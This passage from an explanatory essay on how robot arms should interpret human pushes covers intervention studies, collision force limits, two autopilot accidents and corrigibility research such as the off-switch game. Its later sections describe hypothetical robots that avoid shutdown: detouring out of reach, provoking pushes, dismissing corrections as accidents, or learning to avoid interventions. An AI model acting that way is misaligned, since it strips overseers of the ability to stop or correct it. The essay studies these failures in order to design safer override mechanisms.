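This is an inference from the paper's numbers, and the researchers may have another explanation. If it is right, their original prediction about missed failures was correct. However, the difference between the robots was no longer significant when the researchers excluded the first four placements. People made needless corrections about equally often with both robots.

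The finding that people corrected the good robot earlier doesn't depend on these labels, but it has other weaknesses. With legible motion, the good robot had only 160 programmed failures, yet people corrected it 211 times, so at least 51 corrections were needless. If these came about halfway along the path on average, they would account for the whole difference in timing, even if people were no stricter about real mistakes. This explanation is less plausible for efficient motion, where there were fewer needless corrections. The analysis also treated all 1,950 corrections as independent, which the researchers acknowledge may have overstated the certainty of the result.

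### What silence is worth

Whichever labels are right, the absence of a correction was a better sign of success with the good robot than with the poor one, mainly because the good robot was more likely to succeed overall. This is the opposite of what the paper's advice implies.

With the labels swapped, people stayed silent for about 94% of the poor robot's successes and 4.1% of its failures, so silence was about 23 times as likely before a success. But the poor robot failed three times as often as it succeeded, so when people stayed silent there was still a 12% chance of failure. With the good robot, silence was only about 13 times as likely before a success, but the chance of failure after silence was just 2.5% because the robot succeeded three times as often as it failed. A robot therefore needs to know roughly how often it is wrong in order to interpret silence.

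The same is true of pushes. According to the appendix's counts and the swapped labels, about 98% of corrections to the poor robot prevented a failure, compared with 83% for the good one. Suppose a much better robot succeeded 99% of the time, and people still caught 93% of its failures and needlessly corrected 6.5% of its successes. Then only about one push in eight would prevent a failure. If that robot treated every push as proof of a mistake, it would mostly learn to avoid things it had done correctly.

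A correction is "needless" here only in the sense that the shape would have landed in the right hole without it. The person may still have disliked the route or the speed. Wang and colleagues also point out that a needless correction still reflects what the task requires. Needless corrections should therefore cause fewer problems when a robot learns from where the person moves the gripper than when it treats a correction as proof that its plan was wrong.

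People would probably miss more failures in a kitchen than in this study. The participants had nothing to do but watch one simple task, and each shape had an obvious right answer. They also thought they were paid for successes, so they had reason to think a missed failure would lose them money, while a needless push took only a little effort. They believed the robot was learning, but it never improved, which may have changed how some of them corrected it.

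### Does more effort mean a more careful correction?

The effort penalty in the reward function assumes that people trade precision against effort and may settle for a rough correction when a better one is too much work. The Yale researchers measured effort as the torque a person applied, added up over the whole correction. They measured precision by how close the gripper ended to the correct position and angle.

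Effort and precision were positively correlated in all six combinations of robot and motion, which the researchers take as support for the assumption. But the correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match. In the strongest case, effort accounts for about 3% of the variation in precision, and four of the six correlations are too small to distinguish from zero. Longer corrections could also produce a weak correlation without any deliberate trade-off, because they add up more torque and give the person more time to aim. The total effort of a push is therefore a poor guide to whether the person put the cup exactly where they wanted it.

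### People often wait

The Yale group later expanded its data to 120 people, 7,435 placements and 3,585 corrections. Of the corrections, 876 came in the first 90% of the arm's planned motion, so about three quarters seem to have come in the last tenth. Some of this delay was unavoidable, because a near miss is hard to see until the shape is almost down. Even so, a robot that treated every moment without a correction as approval would count most of its path to the wrong hole as approved.

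Some people deliberately wait before intervening. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people supervised a mobile robot exploring an area. One experienced participant described giving the robot enough time to explore by itself before stepping in. Novices relied on clear signs, such as the robot stopping or failing to make progress.

A lack of progress also seems to prompt people more than a single bad move does. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and used a 3D mouse to take over. Just before a takeover, the robot's individual actions were about as good as at other times, but its recent progress had stalled or reversed. The study's protocol had people step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, which may partly explain this result.

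Predicting interventions was still difficult. A model based on recent progress found 61% of the interventions in data it had not trained on, but only 17.5% of its predictions were right. A model based on the quality of the latest action found 45% of the interventions, and 11.4% of its predictions were right. Random guesses made as often as people actually intervened would have been right 8.4% of the time.

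The corrections were also not reliably better than the actions they replaced. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of cases. Teegavarapu and colleagues judged the actions against a reference solution they had trained for each task, so a person who preferred to grasp an object from the other side could score badly without doing anything wrong. Participants also steered with a mouse, which is clumsier than taking hold of an arm. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about methods that assume a correction is an improvement at every moment.

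### What the timing of a push adds

If people step in for a reason, the moment they choose may help reveal what they want. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang and colleagues tested this on the enlarged data. Their software considers a grid of possible goals. For each one, it estimates how likely a person with that goal would be to step in at that moment, and how well the goal fits the place where they took hold of the gripper and their first movement. It then combines the two:

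P(goal) ∝ P(timing | goal)^0.8 × P(start of the correction | goal)^0.2

Suppose the robot is carrying the cup towards the left-hand saucer when a person takes hold of it. A person who wants the right-hand saucer is four times as likely to step in at that moment as one who wants the left-hand saucer, but only half as likely to make the first movement observed. The right-hand saucer is then about 2.6 times as probable as the left-hand one, or 73% probable if those are the only two candidates.

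Combining timing with location gave better inferences about the goal than using either alone, as long as the researchers left out corrections in the last tenth of the path. When they included those, the combination did worse than location alone, probably because people were by then taking hold of the gripper close to the goal. Timing helps the robot guess where a correction is heading before the person finishes it, but it added nothing once the person had let go, because people usually released the gripper very near the right hole.

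The same paper's model for predicting interventions beat one built on the standard rationality assumption, and it generally improved when the researchers removed the distance to the goal from its inputs. They suggest that people pay less attention to how far the arm has to go than to whether it seems to be on course.

In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang also uses the robot's behaviour before the push. The method turns the 876 earlier corrections into pairs of moments, one of which the person presumably liked better, and trains a neural network to score behaviour accordingly. Another network uses the recent scores to forecast when the person will step in. Wang compared several ways of forming the pairs:

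| Assumption behind the pairs | Error in inferring the goal (0 is perfect) | Average error in forecasting the push |
|---|---|---|
| At each moment, the corrected motion is better than the planned motion it replaced | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| The robot's behaviour keeps getting worse until the person steps in | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| The robot's behaviour improves to a peak, then gets worse | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

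Behaviour after the push predicted the goal better than behaviour before it did, but predicted timing less well. A model that combined the top two rows roughly matched the better of the two on each task, and did not do significantly worse with people it had not trained on. Shuffling the order of its scores made its forecasts worse, so it was using their trend as well as their typical level.

The combined model also beat a method adapted from *MILE* (2025), which assumes that people step in when they think they could do sufficiently better than the robot would. In that paper's study, people took over a real robot around 30–40% of the time, and the original method predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds.

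Wang's forecasts used information that a working robot would lack. The forecaster was given the correct hole, and every recording it used ended in a push, so it had to predict only when the push would come. Wang has not yet used the learned scores to control a robot.

### Behaviour that nobody corrects

Even if people stepped in exactly when the robot was wrong, the absence of interventions might not show the robot what to do. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, simulate a landing craft with a supervisor who stops it whenever it descends too fast near the ground. When they trained the craft with RLIF, it learned to avoid being stopped by staying away from the ground altogether.

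The more behaviours the supervisor's stops rule out, the more the robot can learn from them. If the supervisor stops every departure from the best action, the robot has to act optimally to avoid being stopped, but if the supervisor stops only one particular mistake, it can do almost anything else, including nothing useful. A coffee robot that learned only to avoid being pushed, for example, could succeed by leaving the cup on the counter. Pronovost and colleagues therefore start with a robot that already partly knows the task, and penalise it both for being stopped and for straying from its original behaviour.

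## What should a robot do before it knows what a push means?

When someone pushes the arm, the robot has to respond before it can work out what they want. Lippi and colleagues' classifier took up to a second to recognise a deliberate push, and a collision is over much sooner. When Rustler and colleagues had a robot arm hit hanging buckets, each impact lasted roughly 20 to 30 milliseconds. The arm took 0.22 seconds to come to rest after detecting contact, so even a stop triggered immediately came too late to soften the impact. Designers therefore have to limit the force of a collision in advance and choose a first reaction that does little harm while the robot is still interpreting the push.

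### Five immediate reactions

Each of the obvious reactions is right in some situations and harmful in others:

| Reaction | Where it helps | Where it harms |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | A sleeve brushes a slow arm | A person is trying to stop the arm |
| Stop and hold position | Someone reaches into the arm's path | The arm has pinned a hand to the table |
| Go limp | The arm has pinned a hand and is carrying nothing | The arm is holding a heavy pan above the hand |
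| Yield along the force | A person pushes the cup away from the lamp | A person is using the arm as a handrail |
| Retreat | The arm has bumped someone who is free to move | A second person is standing behind the arm |

Stopping may not be the safest choice, because an arm that holds its position also holds whatever it has trapped. If it is pressing on a hand with 100 N when it stops, it may keep pressing with about 100 N. In the trapped-hand part of their test, Rustler and colleagues used a force gauge in place of the hand. The arm stopped for a second, during which a person's hand would have stayed trapped, and then moved on to its next position, which lifted it off the gauge.

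An arm goes limp when its motors support only its own weight and that of its load, so anyone can push it aside. This lets a person free a trapped hand, as long as the robot's software has the correct weight for the load. If the software doesn't account for a 3 kg pan, the arm sinks with a force of about 30 N, possibly onto the hand. Cutting the power can leave the hand trapped, because many arms have brakes that lock when the power goes off.

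A robot that balances on legs can fall over if it loses power. *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, an ISO committee draft, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Someone who presses a humanoid's emergency stop because it is gripping their sleeve may cause it to fall on them.

Yielding works well for a trapped hand, because the hand presses back on the arm in the direction that would free it. It is also the right response to most corrections. But the person's force may move the cup somewhere it shouldn't go, so Lippi and colleagues limit how the arm yields. At each moment, the software calculates the motion that the person's force would produce, then finds the closest motion that satisfies a list of constraints. One constraint keeps a held bottle or mug within about 11 degrees of its intended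 orientation, and another keeps the gripper above the table. A person can push the cup down or sideways but can't easily tip it over.

When the classifier labels a contact accidental, the same system retreats until every part of the robot is about 40 cm from the person. This gives room to someone who has just been hit, but it would also pull the gripper away from a person whose correction the classifier had misread. Rustler and colleagues point out that reversing the part of the arm that was hit is safe only with a single contact. With two, backing away from one person could drive the arm into the other.

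A reasonable first reaction for the coffee arm is to slow down and yield, within limits that keep the cup upright. Slowing down also gives a classifier time to interpret the push. At 5 cm per second, the arm moves only 5 cm while the classifier takes a second to decide. The main exception is when someone is using the arm as a handrail and needs it to stay where it is.

### How hard may a robot hit someone?

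ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the second edition of a standard usually called ISO 10218-2, contains the current rules for industrial robot installations. One arrangement it covers is power and force limiting, in which a moving robot may touch people as long as the contact stays within limits for the part of the body it touches. The limits used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066, but IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, reports that the document's content is now part of the standard. The limits appear in an annex marked "informative", which means they are guidance.

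The force limits depend on whether the robot clamps part of the body against something (quasi-static contact) or pushes a part that is free to recoil (transient contact). For the back of the hand, Rustler and colleagues give the limits as 140 N when clamped and 280 N when free.

To predict the force before an impact, the standard's formula treats the collision as two masses meeting through a spring:

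F = v √k / √(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

Here v is the robot's speed, k is the stiffness of the body part, m_R is the moving mass of the robot and m_H is the mass of the body part. The standard's simple estimate of m_R is half the mass of the robot's moving parts, whichever part of the robot does the hitting. Rustler and colleagues replace it with the effective mass, which is how heavy the part feels when something pushes on it in its direction of travel, u:

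m_R = 1 / (uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

J is the Jacobian for that part and M is the arm's inertia. The denominator is the part's acceleration per newton of force, so dividing 1 by it gives a mass.

If part of the robot's arm feels like 4 kg and moves at 0.4 m/s, the predicted force of a collision is about 167 N, using the researchers' values for a person (a stiffness of 75,000 N/m and an arm of 5.6 kg). The robot may carry on if the person's hand is free, but should stop if the hand is trapped, because the force is then over the limit. At 0.6 m/s, the same part would hit with about 250 N, which is still within the limit for a free hand, but a part that feels like 15 kg would exceed that limit, at about 330 N.

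At 0.4 m/s, the real robot finished a pick-and-place task in 6.3 seconds when it carried on after light contacts, compared with 21 seconds when it stopped at every touch. The method adapts only to the part of the robot that was hit. The robot can't sense which part of the person it has touched, so the method applies the limits for the back of the hand to every contact. The robot also can't sense whether a hand is trapped, so the researchers specified in advance where clamping could occur.

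The measurements also show that stopping can do little about the first impact. Across 60 clamping impacts at 0.4 m/s, the force averaged 117 N after correction for foam padding, with a standard deviation of 53 N. The average is below 140 N, but if the forces followed a bell curve, about a third of the impacts would have been above it. Some of the spread came from differences in how squarely the arm hit the gauge. The researchers describe the tests as showing that the method is feasible, not as a full safety validation.

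These limits don't determine whether the robot should give way to the 10 N push on the coffee cup, which is a fourteenth of the limit for a clamped hand. ISO (2025) also doesn't cover the kitchen, because it excludes places open to the public or to adults who aren't working there.

### When is it worth yielding?

If a push is too gentle to injure anyone, the choice depends on how likely it is to be a correction and what each mistake would cost. Suppose that ignoring a real correction costs 20, perhaps because the coffee ends up on a laptop. Yielding to an accident costs 1, because the cup arrives a little late. The right response costs nothing in either case. If p is the probability that the push is a correction, ignoring it costs 20p on average and yielding costs 1 − p. Yielding is cheaper when

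20p > 1 − p, or p > 1/21

So the robot should yield whenever the chance that a push is a correction is above about 5%, even though most of the pushes it yields to may be accidents.

In the busy kitchen imagined earlier, nine contacts in ten are accidental. If deliberate pushes there are usually corrections, the robot should therefore yield at first. If the classifier then labels the contact accidental, the chance that it was deliberate drops to about 2%, and the robot should go back to its task. In the cook's kitchen, there is still a 60% chance that the push was deliberate after the same label, so the robot should keep yielding.

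The threshold rises quickly if yielding is itself dangerous. Imagine that a toddler is sitting beside the table and the cup might spill on her if the arm moves off its path. If this adds d to the cost of yielding, whatever the push meant, the robot should yield only when p > (1 + d)/21:

| Added cost of yielding, d | Yield if the chance of a correction is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 10 | 52% |
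| 20 or more | Never |

The robot can also stop instead of yielding or carrying on. Suppose the penalty for stopping is 4 if the push was a correction, because the person has to push again, and 1 if it was an accident. When yielding is safe, it is always better than stopping. When d is 10, stopping is always better than yielding, and it is better than carrying on once the chance of a correction is above 1/17, or about 6%.

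A small chance of severe harm can reverse that. If there is a 1% chance that the arm has trapped a hand, and leaving it trapped counts as 1,000 units of harm, the average harm from stopping goes up by 10. Yielding is then once again slightly better than stopping, despite the toddler. These harm values are invented, and real ones would be hard to agree on, but the example shows why no single fixed reaction can be right everywhere and why a robot needs to consider its surroundings as well as the push.

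### Two autopilots

Aircraft designers have long used a cruder rule, in which the autopilot gives way to the pilot at a fixed force. Two fatal accidents show how this rule can fail.

On the night of 29 December 1972, Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 was flying west from Miami on autopilot at 2,000 feet while its crew investigated a landing-gear light that hadn't come on. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973) explains that a firm enough push or pull on the control wheel would switch the autopilot from holding altitude to holding pitch angle, which light forces on the wheel would then change. The switch took 15 pounds of force (67 N) with one of the two autopilot computers and 20 pounds (89 N) with the other, which the Board believed was in use.

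Nearly five minutes before the crash, the aircraft gave a slight downward jolt, which suggests that altitude hold had switched off. At about that time, the captain was telling the flight engineer to go and check the nose wheel, and the Board thought it conceivable that the captain pushed the control wheel as he turned. Losing altitude hold didn't trigger a disconnection warning. A light went out on the control panel and the letters "ALT" disappeared from the displays, but the lever that engaged the autopilot stayed where it was.

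The crew corrected an initial loss of 100 feet. Later, reductions in engine power and slight nose-down movements of the controls started a descent that nobody noticed. A half-second tone sounded when the aircraft was 250 feet too low, but no one reacted. A flashing light would normally have accompanied the tone, but the airline's version of the system kept the light off below 2,500 feet, according to the FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011 Eastern Airlines Flight 401, N310EA*. The crash killed 94 passengers and 5 crew, and two survivors later died of their injuries. The Board named the crew's failure to monitor their instruments as the probable cause, and never established that anyone had bumped the wheel.

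In the second accident, the pilots deliberately pushed hard, and the autopilot didn't give way. China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300, was approaching Nagoya in Japan on 26 April 1994. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the first officer accidentally triggered a lever that puts the aircraft into go-around mode, in which it abandons the landing and climbs. The crew then engaged the autopilots without leaving that mode. On the captain's instructions, the first officer kept pushing the control wheel forward against strong resistance to bring the aircraft back down to the approach path.

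His push moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tail, to bring the nose down. The autopilot responded by tilting the whole horizontal tail to bring the nose up, and within 18 seconds the tail was close to its limit. When engine power later increased, the nose rose steeply, and the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

An NTSB recommendation letter (1994) explains why pushing didn't work. Above 1,500 feet, a force of about 33 pounds (147 N) on the control column would have disconnected the autopilot. Below that height, in landing or go-around mode, no amount of force would, and pushing against the autopilot made it move the tail further in the opposite direction. The autopilot moved the tail almost silently, without the warning sound pilots heard when they adjusted it themselves in manual flight.

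Airbus had already issued a modification that let the same force disconnect the autopilot in those modes above 400 feet. It had classed the change as "Recommended", and the airline was waiting to install it until the flight computers needed repair. The first officer was pushing from about 1,000 feet, so on a modified aircraft a hard enough push would have disconnected the autopilot. The NTSB thought either a disconnection or an alert about the moving tail would probably have prevented the accident.

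No change to the threshold would have helped in both cases. A higher threshold makes people less likely to switch off an automatic function by accident, but it also makes it harder to take over on purpose. On the Airbus, the effect of a push also depended on height and mode, and the crew would have had to remember this while struggling with the controls.

A robot arm can build up the same kind of hidden opposition. Some controllers keep adding motor force for as long as the arm is off its path. If the controller adds 2 N every second and a person holds the cup down for five seconds, the arm ends up lifting 10 N harder than when they started. The person has to keep pushing harder to hold the cup still, and if they let go, it jumps. An arm that yields should stop this build-up as soon as it detects a person's force.

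### Showing how the robot took the push

In both accidents, the crew misunderstood what the autopilot was doing. A person who pushes a robot down by 5 cm can see that it has moved, but not whether it will stay there, return when they let go, or carry every cup low from now on. The robot needs to show which of these it will do, early enough for the person to object.

Flight 401 suggests that the robot's signal should last until someone responds, identify the change, and be the same for everyone nearby. The crew would have had to notice a light going out, which is much easier to miss than one coming on. The tone lasted half a second and didn't indicate what was wrong. The two pilots' displays could also disagree. If the more sensitive computer had been in control, a push of between 15 and 20 pounds would have turned off altitude hold while the first officer's display still showed it as on.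 After yielding to a push, the coffee arm could say "carrying it lower from now on" and show the new path as a line of light on the table. If the person only wanted to clear the lamp, they could lift the cup back up.

The arm should also signal when it is blocking a push. If its tilt limit stops it from tipping the cup any further, the person may feel only resistance and push harder, as the first officer did at Nagoya. The arm could briefly vibrate its gripper and give the words "tilt limit", so that the person knows more force won't help.

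Accidental pushes are harder to handle this way. If the captain of Flight 401 did nudge the control wheel, he probably didn't know it, so he had no reason to check how the autopilot had responded. The same is true of someone who backs into the coffee arm while talking to a friend. They won't notice a signal that they could only feel by holding the gripper or see by looking at the arm's screen.

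## Should a robot obey a push it may have misread?

At Nagoya, the autopilot worked against a pilot who was trying to overrule it. AI safety researchers call a machine corrigible if it lets people stop, correct or redirect it without working against them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) divides the idea into four parts. A corrigible system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the damage. It preserves people's ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

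Soares and colleagues were thinking of future machines capable enough to disable a shutdown button or talk people out of pressing it. They call it straightforward to make a simple machine stop when someone presses a button. A push is a much less reliable signal, because software has to infer both whether it happened and whether the person meant it. A robot arm can therefore ignore its user without any advanced capabilities, just by classifying the push as an accident.

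A coffee robot may well need correcting, for any of the three reasons *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives for changing an AI system's goal after deployment. The designers may have specified the goal badly, the robot may have generalised wrongly from its training, or people's preferences may have changed.

Soares and colleagues had a system's programmers in mind, but anyone within reach can push a robot's arm. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes corrigible goals as ones that allow changes requested "through designated channels", so designers have to decide whether a push is such a channel, and for whom. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the shutdown button with any kind of shutdown request, which could include a hand on the gripper, and requires obedience only in specified circumstances. But if the robot itself judges whether those circumstances apply, it can still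 misread a push and conclude that it doesn't have to stop.

### Paying a robot to accept correction

Designers could reward a robot for stopping when someone pushes it, but Soares and colleagues proved that such a reward can be too small or too large. Suppose the coffee robot gets a reward of 2 for finishing a trip and 0 for being stopped, and people stop one trip in four. Its average reward is 1.5 per trip, so it gains from any detour out of people's reach that lowers its reward by less than 0.5. If the reward for being stopped is 3 instead, the robot gains by provoking a push, perhaps by tilting the cup.

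Making both outcomes equally valuable removes these incentives, but *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that an indifferent robot will still avoid the place where people can stop it if the detour earns even a trivial extra reward. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all five of their requirements for a shutdown button.

The effort penalty used in learning from pushes could create a similar incentive. A robot can reduce a person's effort by doing what they want or by staying out of reach. The arm that Losey and colleagues built plans using only the task's features, so it has no incentive to avoid people.

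### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is unsure what a person wants. The robot has a plan and tries to maximise value for the person, but only the person knows what the plan is worth to them. The robot can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce the plan and let the person decide.

Let U be the plan's value, with switching off worth zero, and let π(U) be the probability that the person allows a plan of that value. The robot's incentive to defer is

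Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over everything the robot thinks U might be. The first term is the value of letting the person decide. The second is the value of whichever is better for the robot to do alone, acting or switching off.

Suppose the coffee arm's planned motion is worth +2 with probability 0.8 and −4 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 on average. Deferring to a person who never makes mistakes is worth 1.6 on average, because they allow the good motions and stop the bad ones. The incentive to defer is the difference, 0.8.

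Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with such a person the incentive is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. The person stops the robot only when the plan is bad, so the robot has nothing to gain by preventing it. This would not hold for a lightning strike that switched the robot off, which would be just as likely when the plan was good.

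Real people make mistakes, which the paper models with

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

When β is close to zero the person chooses almost perfectly, and when it is very large they might as well toss a coin. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π′(U) measures how steeply the chance of approval rises with the plan's value, and P(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from the person's knowledge, and the second is what it would lose if people overruled it at random. Deferring helps only if the robot is unsure enough and the person reliable enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

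In this model of human error, people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. With a β of 1, a person stops a plan worth −4 about 98% of the time and a plan worth −0.1 only 52% of the time. Accidental pushes don't fit the model, because how often someone's elbow hits the arm has little to do with the stakes. For purely accidental pushes, π′ is zero, and only the loss remains in the formula.

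### How accidents cancel deference

Suppose the person pushes the coffee arm on 90% of the trips where its motion is bad, and also bumps it on 10% of the trips where its motion is good. In 100 trips, the arm receives 18 pushes on bad trips and 8 on good ones. Continuing after a push is worth, on average,

(8 × 2 − 18 × 4) / 26 = −2.15

Stopping is worth zero, so the robot yields. In a more crowded kitchen, people might bump the arm on half of the good trips. It then receives 40 pushes on good trips and the same 18 on bad ones, and continuing is worth

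(40 × 2 − 18 × 4) / 58 = +0.14

The robot now does slightly better by ignoring the push.

| | Bumps on 10% of good trips | Bumps on 50% of good trips |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the motion is bad, given a push | 69% | 31% |
| Value of continuing after a push | −2.15 | +0.14 |
| Average value of a trip if every push stops the arm | 1.36 | 0.72 |
| Average value of a trip if the arm ignores pushes | 0.80 | 0.80 |

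The person's judgement is equally good in both kitchens, since they want the same things and catch 90% of bad motions in each. Noise from bumps is enough on its own to remove the robot's reason to defer once bumps occur on more than 45% of good trips.

The person could push again. If the second push were independent of the first, continuing after both would be worth about −0.69 in the crowded kitchen, so the robot would yield. But if someone leans on the arm twice, both pushes may be part of the same accident, and on a bad trip the coffee may reach the laptop before the second push.

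### Later versions of the game

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow the robot to have any belief about U and the person to make any pattern of mistakes. They show that the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the plan is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the person's chance of deciding correctly in each case. Deferring is worth

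p⁺ r⁺ e⁺ + p⁻ (1 − r⁻) e⁻

where p is the probability of each case, e the plan's average value and r the chance of a correct decision, with + for good plans and − for bad ones. (The theorem as printed has r⁻ where its proof has 1 − r⁻. The proof's version is the one that makes sense.) For the coffee arm in the quieter kitchen, this gives 0.8 × 0.9 × 2 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 4 = 1.36, as in the table.

The model represents a mistaken person as someone who briefly wants the opposite of what is good for them. This is an odd way to describe an accidental bump, but the robot's calculations are the same whether the person judges badly or judges well and bumps the robot by accident. The difference matters to a designer because better sensors can filter out bumps but can't improve anyone's judgement.

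In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) add a stage in which the person first sends the robot some comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter makes the better risotto. The robot estimates the person's tastes from these, then decides whether to try a new recipe, keep the old one or let the person choose. Benavoli and colleagues proved that if people sometimes choose wrongly and the robot has no uncertainty about their tastes, deferring is never the best option. Even if the robot is uncertain, the person may be too unreliable to be worth asking. If communication carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty won't defer even to someone who always chooses well.

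In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each, a robot that kept only its single best estimate of the person's tastes never deferred.

The arm that learns preferences from pushes also keeps only a single best estimate of those preferences, so if it calculated whether each push was worth obeying, it would have no reason to give way to a person who sometimes makes mistakes. It gives way because its impedance controller yields to force regardless of the learning software's estimate.

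In all these versions, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether their operating system is old or new, and only the assistant knows which system its code suits. Code for the new system crashes the old one, while code for the old system fails harmlessly on the new one. The pair can average at most 1 point if the assistant always asks before running the code, but they average 1.75 if it asks only when the code might cause a crash. The best policy for both can therefore include acting without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational.

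A robot arm may be in a similar position, since it can feel how full the cup is while the person can see the lamp. Garber and colleagues proved that better communication never reduces the value the pair can achieve, but that limited communication can make the best robot defer less. Clearer signals from the arm are still useful, but they can't guarantee that it will stop when someone pushes it.

### Obey everything, or weigh the evidence?

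The simplest policy is to obey every push. What this means is fairly clear for movement, because the arm can stop or go where the force sends it. It isn't clear when the robot is learning a person's preferences, because even a perfectly obedient robot has to interpret a push before it can learn from it.

A robot could instead obey in proportion to its evidence. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare a robot that follows every order with one that infers what the person wants from all the orders so far and acts on that. They prove that blind obedience is the best policy only if the person is perfectly rational. With anyone else, a robot with a correct model of the person does better by sometimes disobeying. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch to manual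 driving by accident.

The weak point is the assumption that the robot's model is correct. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model lacked some of the features people cared about disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than one that obeyed every order. A robot whose model included irrelevant extra features was more obedient, and still did better than one that always obeyed. They suggest that a robot should obey its first few orders unconditionally (ten in their simulation) and check whether its model can explain them. If it can't, the robot should keep obeying. They recommend erring on the side of obedience until models of people improve.

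A robot can follow this advice and still use the confidence method for handling unintended corrections if it separates obeying from learning. Under that method, the robot learns less from a push that its features can't explain. Such a push is a good reason to stop, even though it is poor evidence of how the person likes their coffee carried.

### Separating stopping from learning

That suggests a layered policy. Any push can halt or deflect the arm, within limits that keep the cup upright, but a push changes what the robot has learned only if there is good evidence of what the person meant. That evidence might be the same correction repeated on several trips, or the person's confirmation of the robot's spoken interpretation. The halting layer doesn't use the reward function or the contact classifier, so a mistake in either can't disable it.

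Carey makes a similar argument with a worked example. A programming error gives a robot a 10% chance of having the wrong reward function, one that rewards an outcome that may be very bad for the person. Letting the person order a shutdown doesn't help, because the wrong reward function gives the robot no reason to comply, and the person loses on average whatever they do. If a hard-coded rule makes the robot obey every shutdown order, the person can get an average reward of 0.9. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even when the rest of the system is badly wrong.

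The rest of the robot must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module. In another version of Carey's game, the faulty robot takes a route on which nobody can give the order, so the hard-coded rule is useless. The coffee arm's equivalent would be a path along the far side of the table.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives similar advice about AI agents that carry out multi-step plans. It recommends putting override mechanisms "outside the agent's reasoning loop" and allowing a range of interventions, from slowing and pausing to shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) has the person send their preferences and a shutdown command as separate parts of a message. A push combines the preferences and the command in a single force, so the robot's software has to separate them.

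Pausing changes the sums for the crowded kitchen. In the off-switch game, a mistaken stop throws away the whole plan. Suppose instead that a bump causes a pause costing 0.2, after which the trip continues, and that people who really object keep the arm stopped. A trip is then worth

0.8 × 2 − 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 4 = 1.44

on average, compared with 0.8 if the arm ignores pushes. The figure of 0.4 is the share of all trips with an accidental bump, and the last term covers the bad motions that nobody stops. The pause is valuable because it gives the person a chance to show which kind of push it was. The arm that recognises digits already pauses in this way.

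Halting a robot must not teach it to avoid being halted. *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a proof by Orseau and Armstrong that some learning algorithms already meet this condition. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) explains that whether an algorithm meets it depends on what the algorithm learns from. Q-learning estimates the value of the best available action, whichever action the robot took, so a person can override the robot without biasing what it learns. Sarsa, a related algorithm, learns from the actions the robot took, including those it took while overridden, and needs a modification to meet the condition. RLIF, by contrast, is designed to train the robot to avoid interventions.

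### Children, bystanders and people who are wrong

If the robot obeys every push, a child can pull hot coffee towards themselves, and a passing guest can change how it carries cups from then on. A robot that weighs the evidence could discount the child's push, but only if it can identify who is pushing, and a force sensor gives the same reading for 10 N from a child as from the owner.

Under the layered policy, the child can stop the arm or move the cup a little, but can't tip the cup or retrain the robot. A bored child could still delay the coffee for a whole afternoon. That seems acceptable in most homes, but less so if the robot is bringing someone medicine.

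Adults can make mistakes too, such as pushing the cup away from the lamp without noticing the laptop behind it. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) discusses when a machine should refuse a command, for example if a blind owner tells a robot guide dog to go when it isn't safe. The paper also proposes letting users override the machine's objection. In one example, a passenger trying to reach a hospital forces a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn. The coffee arm could similarly stop short of the laptop, explain the problem, and continue only if its owner confirms the request out loud.

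This works only if stopping is safe. Soares and colleagues note that defining safe shutdown is itself a difficult problem, and it is the main problem for an arm holding a hot pan above someone's hand.

### When "accident" becomes an excuse

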